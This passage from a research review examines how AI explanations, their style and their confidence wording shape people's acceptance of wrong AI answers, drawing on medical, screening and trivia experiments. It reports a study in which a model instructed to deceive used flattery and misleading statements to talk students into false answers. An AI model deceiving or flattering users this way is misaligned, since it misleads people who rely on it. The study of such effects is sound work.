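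That conclusion needs some care, because accuracy that starts at 11.5% has little room to fall. A physician who replaces her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's has accepted bad advice without becoming less accurate. To detect this, researchers have to count how many people give the AI's specific wrong answer before and after seeing it. Researchers can't calculate the physicians' A0, A1 and A2 from accuracy alone, so the physicians' text share remains unknown.

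Xu and colleagues gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, so the two groups can be compared on tasks of equal difficulty. They called participants "deferential" if they were right only on cases where the AI was right. The share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among the students than among the physicians. But a student who knows too little to get the other cases right meets this definition even without following the AI. The same problem affects the finding that deferential laypeople started out less accurate than other laypeople (65.8% against 72.5%).

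The text also affected the two groups' confidence differently. Among physicians who read it, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI. For laypeople given a wrong verdict, the text weakened the connection between confidence and accuracy.

### Who answers first

Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the AI's output. Some gave their own diagnosis first, while others saw the output first and then reconsidered with it hidden. Final accuracy was nearly the same with either order. Seeing the AI's output first raised the proportion of deferential laypeople by 8.4 points on average, but the increase was not significant after adjustment for their backgrounds. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19.0 points and occurred with the language model's text.

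Columbia DBMI describes physicians who saw the AI first as "noticeably more likely to defer". The published abstract is more cautious, which fits the numbers better. It says that seeing the AI first "may lead to stronger anchoring bias", the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees.

The order also matters for measurement because someone who has already recorded an answer may be reluctant to change it, which would lower both A1 and A2. A separate arm that never sees the AI avoids this problem, but neither study had one.

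### Why one share is twice the other

The two text shares come from very different situations, so neither is a general estimate of the effect of explanations. Jones and colleagues chose questions on which students were confident and right, and a one-line contradiction gives such students little reason to change their answers. Laypeople judging moles were right only about 70% of the time on their own. A medical AI's label with a confidence figure gives someone that unsure a strong reason to follow it, so the bare answer had more influence relative to the text.

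The texts also differed greatly. The students talked to a model that could answer their objections and was allowed to lie. The model in the mole study was told to explain the label in as few words as possible, in bullet points, and to list only signs it was certain of. Xu and colleagues attribute the text's effect to fluent, authoritative narrative, but a few bullet points are a weak test of that idea. The bullet points also came from an early model that could interpret images, and participants read them in 2024. A full paragraph from a current chatbot, like the one in the mole example, might well account for a larger share of the effect.

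Time is another difference. A student can read a hint in a second or two, while the conversations in the first experiment lasted 1.2 minutes on average. Some people might reconsider an answer just because they spend longer on it, and the formula would include those changes in the text's effect. Giving the bare arm the same time would remove the problem. Longer conversations weren't more persuasive in the third experiment, but students could end them when they liked, perhaps as soon as they were convinced.

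The formula also assumes additivity, meaning that the bare answer has the same effect with or without text, and the text adds its own effect to it. Whether effects add up depends on how one measures them. Among students who got feedback, a perfect record instead of a wholly wrong one raised acceptance by 19 percentage points for hints and 46 for conversations. On this scale, a good reputation and a conversation seem to reinforce each other. But the good record multiplied the odds of switching (the chance of switching divided by the chance of not switching) by about five for hints and eight for conversations, a difference that could be due to chance. Jones and colleagues therefore consider it possible that reputation and conversation work independently.

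The choice of scale can reverse which contributes more, the bare answer or the text. The hint multiplied the odds of switching by about seven from the chance baseline, and the conversation multiplied them by about another three and a half. Measured in logarithms of the odds, which let multiplied effects add up, the bare answer accounts for 61% of the total and the text for 39%. Percentage points are better for judging harm because they reflect how many people end up wrong, but they don't show that the text had the stronger effect.

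### Text can also make people more deferential

Even an accurate measure of how much the text adds to people's acceptance of wrong answers doesn't isolate persuasion, because some of the increase may come from people deferring more to a system whose text makes it seem expert.

Jones and colleagues' results suggest that trust in the source contributes to the conversation's effect. Among students who got feedback, the conversation added 42 points to the effect of the hint when the AI had always been right, but only 15 when it had always been wrong. The model had the same instructions in both cases, so its arguments on the last question should have been about equally good. Distrust might instead have made students examine the arguments more closely. Jones and colleagues had predicted a similar effect in their first experiment, expecting students with a less reliable adviser to be better at telling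 true claims from false ones, but they found no consistent sign of it.

They also used a language model to label the tactics in all 3,563 conversations. Flattery and misleading statements were correlated with success, while mathematics and appeals to general principles were not. Flattery in the AI's opening message predicted success especially well, even though praise for the student is irrelevant to what happens to the water in the pool. These correlations don't show that flattery caused anyone to switch, which would require an experiment that assigned flattery at random.

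In the first three experiments, students who scored higher on need for cognition, a measure of how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, switched less often, by about 4 points for each standard deviation. Students who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about physics, logic or probability started out more accurate on those subjects, but they gave in to the AI just as often.

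## Checking whether expertise and workload change the result

Psychology students who rate their physics knowledge highly are still not physics experts. Other researchers have tested AI advice with and without explanations on people who do the task professionally or are training to: screeners of start-up proposals, medical students and radiologists. Explanations made wrong advice more influential among the screeners and medical students. Among the radiologists, the effect seems to have depended on the kind of explanation.

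### Start-up proposals in two and a half minutes

MIT Solve, a programme that funds social enterprises, receives more proposals than its staff can comfortably screen. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024) first described a study in which 228 people screened 48 proposals for a health challenge and made 3,002 decisions to pass or reject them. The 72 staff, reviewers and affiliates of MIT Solve counted as experts, and the other 156 people were students. Each person worked in two of three conditions: without AI, with GPT-4's verdicts alone on five criteria, and with those verdicts plus a written rationale.

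The full application was on the screen in every condition, so screeners could check the AI's conclusions against it. But a timer counted down only two and a half minutes for each proposal. Screeners with rationales took no longer than the others, so reading a rationale left them less time for the application.

Without AI, screeners made the same decision as the AI 54% of the time. This rose to 73% with the bare verdict and 75% with the rationale, so on average the rationale added almost nothing. Three of the criteria were factual, such as whether the product had reached the prototype stage, and two were matters of opinion, such as whether the proposal deserved a reviewer's time. Rationales made no difference when the AI rejected a proposal on factual grounds. But when it rejected one as a matter of opinion, screeners also rejected it 24% of the time without AI, 44% with the bare verdict and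 56% with the rationale. The rationale therefore accounts for about 36% of the AI's influence on these decisions.

Many of the rejections may have been right, so that figure doesn't measure harm. MIT Solve wanted to screen out more than half of the proposals, and the researchers had set the AI's pass mark accordingly. They needed an outside standard to identify errors, and as they made more use of one, their conclusions about explanations became harsher. In their 2024 abstract, Lane and colleagues stressed how rationales swayed matters of opinion. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) reported that both kinds of AI advice beat unaided screening, but that rationales didn't improve quality further.

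In the 2026 version, only the AI's verdicts without rationales improved decisions. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes it as finding that rationales led screeners to follow the AI's rejections in particular, "substantially increasing false negatives", which are proposals that screeners rejected but an independent expert panel would have advanced. Okoone's company blog post *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* (2026) reports that rationales also led screeners to pass fewer proposals that the panel would have rejected.

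In ESSEC Knowledge's podcast *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox*, co-author Charles Ayoubi said that when the AI wrongly recommended rejecting a good proposal, people who saw only the verdict overrode it 80% of the time, compared with 40% for people who also saw a rationale. Acceptance of the wrong advice therefore tripled, from 20% to 60%. Ayoubi didn't say how many proposals this covers. It could be only a few, because the AI rejected just 28 of the 48 proposals and some of those rejections were correct. The 40-point gap is also far larger than the 12-point gap for all opinion-based rejections, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

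### What the mouse clicks show

Lane and colleagues also counted mouse clicks to measure how closely screeners engaged with a proposal. Their 2024 abstract says that deeper engagement with factual rejections led to more overrides, particularly when the AI gave a rationale. The underlying regression supports a weaker claim. Among screeners without AI, those who clicked more were much more likely to reject these proposals. Among screeners with rationales, the connection was weaker but in the same direction, so those who clicked more agreed with the AI slightly more often. The AI did have less influence on heavy clickers, since those with a rationale decided more like those who had no AI.

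For opinion-based rejections, the AI's verdict alone had more influence on people who clicked more, perhaps because they looked for and found a reason the AI hadn't given. When the AI gave a rationale, there was no reliable link between clicking and influence. Lane and colleagues suggest that having a reason on the screen removed the need to look. The 2026 version, as Wright quotes it, makes the stronger claim that narratives work by "substituting persuasive text for independent verification".

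The clicks alone are weak evidence for that. Screeners chose how much to click, and those who already doubted the AI may have clicked more to find grounds for disagreeing. The count also covers the whole page, so it doesn't distinguish checking the application from clicking elsewhere.

### Medical students with a diagnosis already in mind

In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues tested 257 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital on 15 real cases each. The students read a case, gave a probability for each diagnosis, saw GPT-4's advice and then revised their probabilities. They earned more money for more accurate probabilities. They could check the advice against the case and their first view. Only some students saw an explanation with the advice. The experiment varied the form of the advice but not the time allowed.

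Explanations raised accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.6 when the AI was wrong. On average, the students' training did not help them use the explanations to tell good advice from bad. Khanna and colleagues report a net benefit of 3.2 points, which seems to leave out the losses. The AI was right 73.4% of the time, so the net benefit should be 0.734 × 4.3 − 0.266 × 4.6, or about 1.9 points.

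Khanna and colleagues inferred how accurate the students thought the AI was from how far the students moved their probabilities. With explanations, the students behaved as if the AI were 88% accurate in the cases where it was right and 79% accurate where it was wrong. Both figures are too high, which fits the paper's conclusion that explanations inflate trust in right and wrong advice alike. But the students still gave right advice more weight. They may have noticed that its reasons were better, or recognised the right diagnosis once they saw it named.

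Students with no clear favourite among the diagnoses lost 14.4 points from wrong advice with an explanation and gained 13.8 from right advice with one, while confident students' scores barely changed. In Jones and colleagues' third experiment, by contrast, a conversation with an AI often overturned even confident answers. One possible reason is that a chatbot, unlike a fixed explanation, can respond to objections.

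### Radiologists and three kinds of explanation

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) recruited 101 radiologists in the United States. They had far more experience, with an average of 13.6 years in medicine. Each diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. Those who received AI advice could check it against the image, and some of those working without AI reported using the internet as they would in practice. The time they took varied, and the researchers adjusted for this in one analysis.

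One group had no AI, and the other three saw GPT-4's advice in different formats. The "standard output" named one diagnosis in about 63 words, often with a brief reason. The second format was a ranked list of five diagnoses, each with a short justification. The third gave step-by-step reasoning for a single diagnosis in about 189 words.

Radiologists who read step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI and 7.2 points more often than those with the standard output (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that such reasoning helps physicians catch the AI's errors, but their figures on how often radiologists followed the AI don't support this very well.

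| Format | AI was right | Right diagnoses followed | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard output | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list (first diagnosis) | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges separate cases with a correct explanation from cases with an incorrect one. Radiologists accepted about 30% of wrong diagnoses that came with step-by-step reasoning, about the same share as with the standard output. The gain from step-by-step reasoning seems to have come from radiologists following right diagnoses more readily, and from the advice being right more often. The advantage over the standard output remained after adjusting for whether the advice was right. But there was no significant advantage when Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, though this excluded many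 of the cases where AI advice could make the most difference.

The ranked list looks much worse. Spitzer and colleagues attribute the high acceptance of its errors to automation bias, and suggest that a list of five feels complete, so physicians stop looking for a sixth possibility. But GPT-4's errors weren't all on the same cases in each format. It was wrong on only four to seven of the 20 cases, depending on the format, and the list's errors may have been more convincing. The acceptance rates also include radiologists who would have made the same mistake without the AI.

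Still, more text does not always make people more likely to accept wrong answers. The step-by-step format was three times as long as the standard output, but radiologists accepted about the same share of wrong diagnoses with both.

### Do experts weigh the reasons or distrust the machine?

Suppose a dermatologist sees the photo of the harmless mole with the wrong verdict and its explanation, and rejects both. She may have weighed the reasons and found that a lopsided shape isn't enough to diagnose melanoma. She may trust the machine less than a layperson does and have given its reasons little thought. Or she may have recognised the mole as harmless from the photo alone.

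These possibilities predict different results. If experts weigh the reasons, good reasons should persuade them more than bad ones, and explanations should improve their discernment. If they distrust the machine, they should also resist answers without explanations, whether right or wrong. If they already know the answer, their discernment should be high even without an explanation, and adding one should make little difference.

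The screening experiment allows a rough comparison. The table shows how much each kind of advice raised agreement with the AI, in percentage points, compared with people in the same group who had no AI. The figures come from the regressions in the 2024 version.

| AI's advice | Experts, bare verdict | Experts, with rationale | Students, bare verdict | Students, with rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
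| Reject, matter of opinion | 12 | 27 | 23 | 34 |
| Reject, factual grounds | 19 | 16 | 23 | 25 |
| Pass | 7 | 3 | 14 | 16 |

On matters of opinion, the experts followed rejections without a rationale less than the students did, but adding a rationale had about as much effect on them (14 points) as on the students (11). The experts seem to have trusted the AI less without being better at resisting its explanations. The last row, the only one in which the groups differed significantly, suggests the opposite. The gap between them was widest when a rationale was present, as would be expected if experts read the AI's praise for a proposal and weren't convinced. Lane and colleagues summarise the effects as consistent across experts and non-experts, which is fair for the rejections. None of these figures separates right advice from wrong, so the experts' resistance may have been good judgement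 or stubbornness.

Trust ratings help a little in separating automation bias from persuasion. On factual rejections, screeners who trusted the AI more were more likely to follow a bare verdict, by about 7 points for each step on a seven-point scale, but trust made no clear difference when the AI gave a rationale. A written reason may therefore persuade people who wouldn't accept the AI's verdict alone. However, when the AI recommended a pass, screeners who trusted it more agreed with it more often, with or without a rationale. Screeners also rated their trust afterwards, so agreeing with the AI may have raised it.

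The radiologists' results suggest that experts don't carefully weigh the reasons. With step-by-step reasoning, they followed right diagnoses 94% of the time when the explanation contained errors and 91% when it didn't. With the ranked list, they followed wrong diagnoses more often when the explanation was also wrong. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the correctness of the diagnosis mattered much more than that of the explanation. This would make sense if the radiologists mostly judged the image for themselves, but with so few wrong cases the evidence is weak.

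No study here settles the question, including the mole study, where the primary care physicians' accuracy was too low to show how much wrong advice they accepted. A decisive experiment would measure experts' and novices' trust in the AI, then give both groups the same right and wrong answers with no reasons, sound reasons or flawed reasons. Experts who weigh reasons would distinguish the sound from the flawed more sharply than other participants.

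Experts can't rely on knowing the answer when a question has no single right one. In *Who's Aligned to Whom*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 practitioners of causal inference (working out from data what causes what) analyse a dataset with an AI agent. At four points in the analysis, two options were defensible, and a coin flip decided which one the agent would argue for. The practitioners chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the arguments convinced the practitioners, or whether they went along with the agent and borrowed its arguments later. The result fits the screening experiment, in which text swayed even the experts on matters of opinion but not on matters of fact.

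### Workload

According to the abstract of a 2025 working-paper version of the screening study, reproduced by the blog Nexus of Ethics, Psychology, Morality, Philosophy and Health Care, explanations increase reliance "under the high cognitive load of rapid innovation screening". That phrase describes the setting rather than a finding about load, because every screener had the same two and a half minutes. The radiologists accepted about as many wrong diagnoses with step-by-step reasoning as with the much shorter standard output. This contrast with the screeners can't be attributed to time pressure, because the two groups also differed in expertise, in the task and in what they read.

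Time pressure could make an explanation either more or less persuasive. A hurried screener may read the AI's rationale instead of the application, which would give the rationale more influence. But she also has less time to follow its argument, so she may rely mostly on the verdict. Shaw and Nave's 30-second limit on puzzles didn't reliably change how selectively people followed the chatbot. Their chatbot always gave a reason, though, so the limit could have strengthened the influence of the explanation and weakened that of the answer, or the reverse, without this showing in the results. To separate the two, researchers would have to vary both the time allowed and the presence of an explanation in the same experiment.

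## Testing whether style alone makes wrong answers acceptable

Researchers can test whether an explanation's style makes a wrong answer more acceptable by keeping the answer and the reasons the same while varying the explanation's length, fluency, tone or expressed confidence. For example, one group of laypeople could read three plain phrases about the harmless mole's lopsided shape, uneven border and mixed colours, while another group reads a polished paragraph that describes the same signs and calls them "clearly concerning". If more people accept "melanoma" after reading the paragraph, the increase must come from its style, because both versions give the same reasons.

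Experiments rarely vary style alone. When researchers prompt a language model to write longer or more confident answers, the claims in those answers usually change too.

### Why easy reading can pass for truth

Processing fluency is the ease with which a person takes in a message. Simple words, large type and strong contrast increase it. *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which people found information more credible when it was easier to process. People also tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen or heard it before, even if it is false. Psychologists attribute this "illusory truth effect" to familiar statements being easier to process.

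Fluency can be a sign of knowledge, since someone who writes clearly about moles often knows something about them. It is a much weaker sign in a language model, whose errors can be just as fluent.

### Reasons with nothing in them

*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment on empty reasons that the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues published in 1978. A researcher asked 120 people at a library photocopier for permission to go first. Some people heard only the request, some also heard that the researcher was in a rush, and others heard that the researcher had "to make copies", which is true of anyone at a photocopier. When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60% agreed when given no reason, 94% when given the real reason and 93% when given the empty one. With 20 pages, the empty reason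 worked no better than none, so people seem to have been less easily satisfied when agreeing meant a longer wait.

Eiband and colleagues tried the same idea on a mock-up of a nutrition app. Thirty people with IT backgrounds used it to plan meals for an imagined mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended a salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations. Ten saw "placebic" explanations, which have the form of a reason but no content, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The other ten saw real explanations of what the app calculated and how certain it was.

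Two of the ten people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine who saw placebic explanations and all ten who saw real ones. Nobody without an explanation chose the salad, but four people in each of the other groups did.

With groups this small, the difference in salad choices may be chance. The placebic text also contained an unsupported promise that people would reach "the best result" with the recommended meal because the algorithm had calculated it. All four people who then chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have been responding to that promise more than to the form of an explanation.

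Poor explanations can also backfire. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, asked people to judge whether Eurovision songs were winners or losers. The AI's "bogus" explanations sounded plausible but didn't reflect how it reached its predictions, and fewer people followed the AI when it gave them than when it gave no explanation. People often have their own opinions about songs, which may make them harder to persuade with a plausible explanation.

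Eiband and colleagues suggest that future studies use an empty explanation as a baseline. This would split the text share in two. In the earlier invented example, adding the explanation raised the number of laypeople who called the harmless mole melanoma from 45 to 52 out of 100. If another 100 read an empty explanation, "This is melanoma because the system found features of melanoma," and 49 of them called it melanoma, four of the seven extra errors would come from seeing something that looks like a reason, and three from what the real explanation says.

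### Longer answers and more confident wording

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) varied both the length and the expressed confidence of language models' answers. In its second experiment, 179 people each saw a model's answers to 40 exam or trivia questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The answers were worded as sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and came with a long explanation, a short one or none. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. Answers without an explanation had about nine words.

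People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident in answers with no explanation. The data were 25 times as likely if long and short explanations affected confidence differently as if they didn't (a Bayes factor of 25). But the longer explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Given a random right answer and a random wrong one, people would rate the right one higher about 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with none, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' own internal probabilities reached about 75% to 78% on this measure in the first experiment.

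Steyvers and colleagues conclude that people read superficially and used length as a cue. That is plausible, but the long and short explanations also differed in the reasons they gave. To get a short explanation, the researchers told the model to use as few words as possible, so it left reasons out. One question asked what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together. The short, confident explanation contained only the argument that they have the same velocity. The long one added that their different masses rule out equal kinetic energy and equal momentum, two of the other options. A reader who found the long version more convincing could have been following the argument.

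People's failure to tell right answers from wrong ones also doesn't show that style alone sways them, because a model can give extra reasons for a wrong answer too, and laypeople may miss the flaw however hard they think. On the exam questions, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, it was right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model's answers they rejected.

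Expressed confidence had a strong effect. People believed "sure" answers most, "somewhat sure" answers less, and "not sure" answers least, with Bayes factors above 100 for each step. Here too, changing the wording sometimes changed the content. When the model had to sound unsure about the carts, it added that they might have different velocities before and after the collision. The nine-word answers are a cleaner comparison because they contain no reasons.

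Readers who judge an answer by how confident its wording sounds are deferring to the system about its own reliability. That can be sensible if the wording reflects the model's internal confidence, but Steyvers and colleagues rotated the wording across questions, so it often didn't. When they looked only at cases where it did, people's ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones better. But people's own answers to the exam questions became no more accurate, since they didn't know enough to replace the AI answers they doubted.

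### Explanations, links and contradictions

A change in confidence doesn't necessarily change anyone's decision. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured both in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 American adults eight factual questions each, with answers from an invented AI system called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither.

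| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 points |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 points |

Discernment was negative without links because Kim and colleagues deliberately chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the wrong answers looked more plausible. Many people would therefore have given Theta's wrong answer without any AI. If half would have, the text share would be 14%, and it would be larger if more than half would have.

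The explanation raised acceptance of wrong answers by only 4.6 points, which on its own could be chance. It had a much larger effect on how well people thought Theta had justified those answers. When the answers had no links, people rated the justification 2.8 out of 7 without an explanation and 5.5 with one. Right answers with an explanation also scored 5.5, so people rated the justifications for false claims as highly as those for true ones.

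Adding an explanation changes both content and style, so these figures can't show how much style contributes. A better clue comes from three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers, which accidentally contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones, although the same model wrote both kinds under the same length limit. This difference suggests that style alone didn't determine whether people accepted an answer.

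Kim and colleagues didn't plan the three contradictions, and the questions where they occurred may have been easier. Even so, most people accepted an answer that its own explanation contradicted. Some may have missed the contradiction, and others may have already believed the false claim.

Links made wrong answers more convincing partly just by being there. For wrong answers without an explanation, adding links raised the rating of the justification from 2.8 to 3.9, although people opened a link in only 28% of those cases. Some participants wrote that an answer seemed more credible simply because it had links. But the links also gave people a way to find the error. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% of those who had links but didn't open any. The people who opened links may have been more careful to begin with. The links in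 this experiment also led to real and relevant pages, and fake or broken links could make an answer more credible without helping anyone find the error.

### A conversational tone

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested 477 people to see whether a chatbot's false claims seem more credible when it presents them conversationally rather than like a reference book. Participants believed they were helping to test a new health assistant, according to a Penn State news article about the experiment, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026). Each submitted one prompt from a list and received false information, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer. People who received the more conversational version found the information more credible.

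Liao and Sundar's explanation is almost the reverse of the usual account of automation bias. They argue that people trusted the chatbot more because its conversational tone made it seem less like a machine. In their view, this tone suppresses the "negative machine heuristic", the assumption that machines are mechanical, can't make subjective judgements and can't detect emotions.

The experiment also showed some people a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Some people had to click a button that checked the answer against evidence before they could continue, some could choose whether to click it, and the rest had no button. Nearly half of those with a choice clicked. McVerry reports that trust fell only among people who clicked, so the warning icon alone didn't lower it. They were also less likely to accept the false claims. People who chose to click may already have been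 suspicious, but this problem doesn't arise in the group that had to click.

Every answer in the experiment was false, so the results can't show whether a conversational tone makes people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones or more trusting of everything. Anderl and colleagues ran two experiments, with 1,222 people in total, in which half of the passages were accurate and half contained errors or contradictions. They presented the same content as a static encyclopedia entry, as an answer that a chatbot typed out on the screen, or as speech from a voice assistant. In the second experiment, people were worse at telling accurate passages from flawed ones when a chatbot typed them than when they appeared as static text. The first experiment found no significant difference between those two formats.

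Processing fluency doesn't explain the chatbot's effect, because people found its text about as easy to process as the encyclopedia's. They reported more social presence, the feeling of interacting with an intelligent being, with the chatbot (about 3.6 out of 7) than with the encyclopedia (about 2.5). The pattern was the same whether the text came from "ChatGPT" and "Wikipedia" or from unnamed equivalents.

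In *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026) showed 405 people in Poland, most of them students, two true and two false health texts. One of the false texts promoted urine therapy, and the other claimed that most people with high blood pressure don't need medication. Each participant saw the texts as online articles, as conversations with ChatGPT or as forum posts, and the researchers kept length, structure and information as similar as they could.

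People generally rated the true texts as more credible than the false ones, but they found the false ones more credible in the ChatGPT and forum formats than as articles. Respect for machines can't explain the forum posts' advantage, because forum posts come from ordinary people. A conversational format could explain both results, although people may also trust forum posts because they seem to come from someone with personal experience. There were only two false texts, so the finding may also depend on those particular claims.

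### Wording designed to persuade

If style alone could make wrong answers acceptable, deliberately persuasive wording should make people accept more of them. Laura Marusich and colleagues tested this in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. Their 320 participants judged 20 cases each and learned after every case whether they had been right. Half predicted whether students would pass a class, and half whether people earned more than a certain income. They all saw GPT-4o's predictions, either alone or with one of three kinds of explanation. The researchers asked the model for a plain explanation, one in "a persuasive style", or one in "a propaganda and logical fallacies style".

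The plain explanation made people follow the AI significantly more often than the prediction alone did. The moderately persuasive version had a slightly smaller effect that fell just short of significance, and the extreme version didn't reliably increase reliance. Marusich and colleagues had predicted that reliance would increase with persuasiveness.

None of the explanations improved people's accuracy. People who saw only the prediction followed right predictions more often than wrong ones. With explanations, people followed more predictions of both kinds, but the increase was at least as large for wrong predictions as for right ones, so discernment fell. The drop in discernment comes from an analysis that the researchers hadn't planned in advance, and is less secure than the overall rise in reliance.

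The extreme version is a poor test of style because its arguments changed too. It described a 28-year-old manager as "wielding her four-year college degree like a sword of triumph", but the instructions also called for fallacies. The confident prose may have attracted some readers while the bad arguments put others off, leaving little overall effect. People also took longest to respond to these explanations, perhaps because the explanations puzzled them.

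The moderately persuasive version is a fairer comparison with the plain one because the two were similar in average length and reading difficulty, and neither was meant to contain fallacies. The lack of a further increase suggests that ordinary persuasive wording adds little once an answer has an explanation. But only 80 people saw each kind of explanation, so the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. The plain explanations were also already fluent and orderly, which may have left little for a more persuasive style to add.

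### From a style effect to its cause

The evidence that style changes how credible an answer seems is stronger than the evidence that it changes what people decide. Studies by Anderl et al. and by Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero come closest to holding content fixed, but they measured ratings rather than decisions. Kim et al. and Marusich et al. did measure decisions, though they mainly compared giving an explanation with giving none. No one has yet shown convincingly that rewording the same reasons makes many more people adopt a wrong answer from a language model.

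If such an experiment found an effect, people would be using the style of the text as a cue, which is closer to deferring to the system than to being convinced by its explanation. The woman with the mole might take an orderly paragraph as a sign of expertise and accept the system's answer. She would then be judging the source, using the text as evidence.

Fluency might also persuade readers without any judgement of the source, because a smooth sentence can make the claim itself feel true. Distrust of the machine might do little to prevent this. A researcher could separate the two routes by telling some participants exactly how often the system is right about moles. If people use polished prose to estimate the system's competence, the prose should influence them less once they know the true figure. Its effect should stay about the same if it makes the claim feel true directly.

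The researchers would also need to check that both versions of each explanation give the same reasons. People who don't know the experiment's purpose could list the reasons they find in each version, and the researchers could discard any pair whose lists differ. The materials should include photos on which the AI is right, so that the researchers can also measure how well people distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If style has no effect, that wouldn't show that people weighed the reasons, because they might have accepted the verdict before reading any of them.

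## Using dual-process theories of persuasion to find how an explanation worked

The same paragraph about the mole can convince one reader because it seems expert and another because its reasons match what she sees in the photo. Psychologists studying speeches and advertisements in the 1970s had a similar problem. An expert speaker made a message more persuasive in some experiments, made no difference in others, and made it less persuasive in a few. Two theories from around 1980 explained these conflicting results by how much the audience thinks. They are called dual-process theories because each describes two ways a message can change someone's mind. Researchers could apply them to AI explanations by varying how much people think and testing whether the reasons or the source then matters more.

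### The elaboration likelihood model

*The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) defines elaboration as how carefully a person thinks about information relevant to the issue. It ranges from no thought to scrutiny of every argument, and it depends on motivation and ability. People are more motivated to think carefully when the issue affects them personally or they are responsible for the decision, and they are better able to do so when they know the subject, understand the message and have no distractions.

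Someone with enough motivation and ability takes the "central route". She compares the arguments with what she already knows, and her attitude follows the favourable or unfavourable thoughts she has in response. Someone who lacks motivation or ability is more likely to take the "peripheral route", where a cue changes her attitude. A cue is anything that can sway her without her assessing the arguments, such as the speaker's credentials.

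The peripheral route can still involve a lot of thinking. Petty and Cacioppo compare two students taking a multiple-choice exam. One has studied, and weighs each option against what he remembers. The other hasn't, so he reasons that "a" is seldom correct and that he has already chosen "c" twice. He may be thinking hard, but only about exams in general. In the same way, someone could spend ten minutes deciding whether to trust an AI system without considering the shape of the mole.

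The woman with the mole has good reason to care about the answer, but she knows little about moles. Petty and Cacioppo expect that people who want to assess the arguments but can't will rely on cues such as the source's credibility. They also consider one-sided elaboration more likely when one of the possible conclusions is threatening, so fear may bias her thinking.

Dual-process theories also predict that beliefs formed on the central route last longer and are better at guiding behaviour and surviving counterarguments. A person who weighs arguments goes back to her knowledge of the subject several times and connects the new points to it. A person who relies on a cue may do so only once, to register that the source seemed credible. But repetition can make a cue-based belief last too, so someone who sees the same verdict from a trusted chatbot every day might come to hold it firmly without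 weighing the reasons for it.

### The heuristic-systematic model

In *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, Chaiken (1980) treats how much people think about a message as a trade-off between effort and reliability. In systematic processing, people try to understand and evaluate the arguments. In heuristic processing, they apply a simple rule learned from experience, such as "experts are usually right". The rule saves effort but leads to more mistakes, so Chaiken expects people to process systematically when being right matters more to them than saving effort.

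The "machine heuristic", a rule of this kind, is the assumption that machines are accurate and impartial, so one can trust their answers. The negative machine heuristic that Liao and Sundar describe is its unfavorable counterpart. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, cite earlier research in which some users of KnowMe, a program that inferred people's personalities from their social media posts, deferred to it about themselves. One user said, "that's who the system says I am".

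Chaiken tested her theory on 183 students, who read an interview in which a university administrator argued either for a three-term academic year or for sleeping less. He came across as likeable by praising undergraduates or unlikeable by insulting them, and he gave either six arguments or two. Students who expected to discuss his topic later changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, whether or not he was likeable. Students who expected to discuss another topic changed their opinions more when he was likeable, and the number of arguments made no significant difference.

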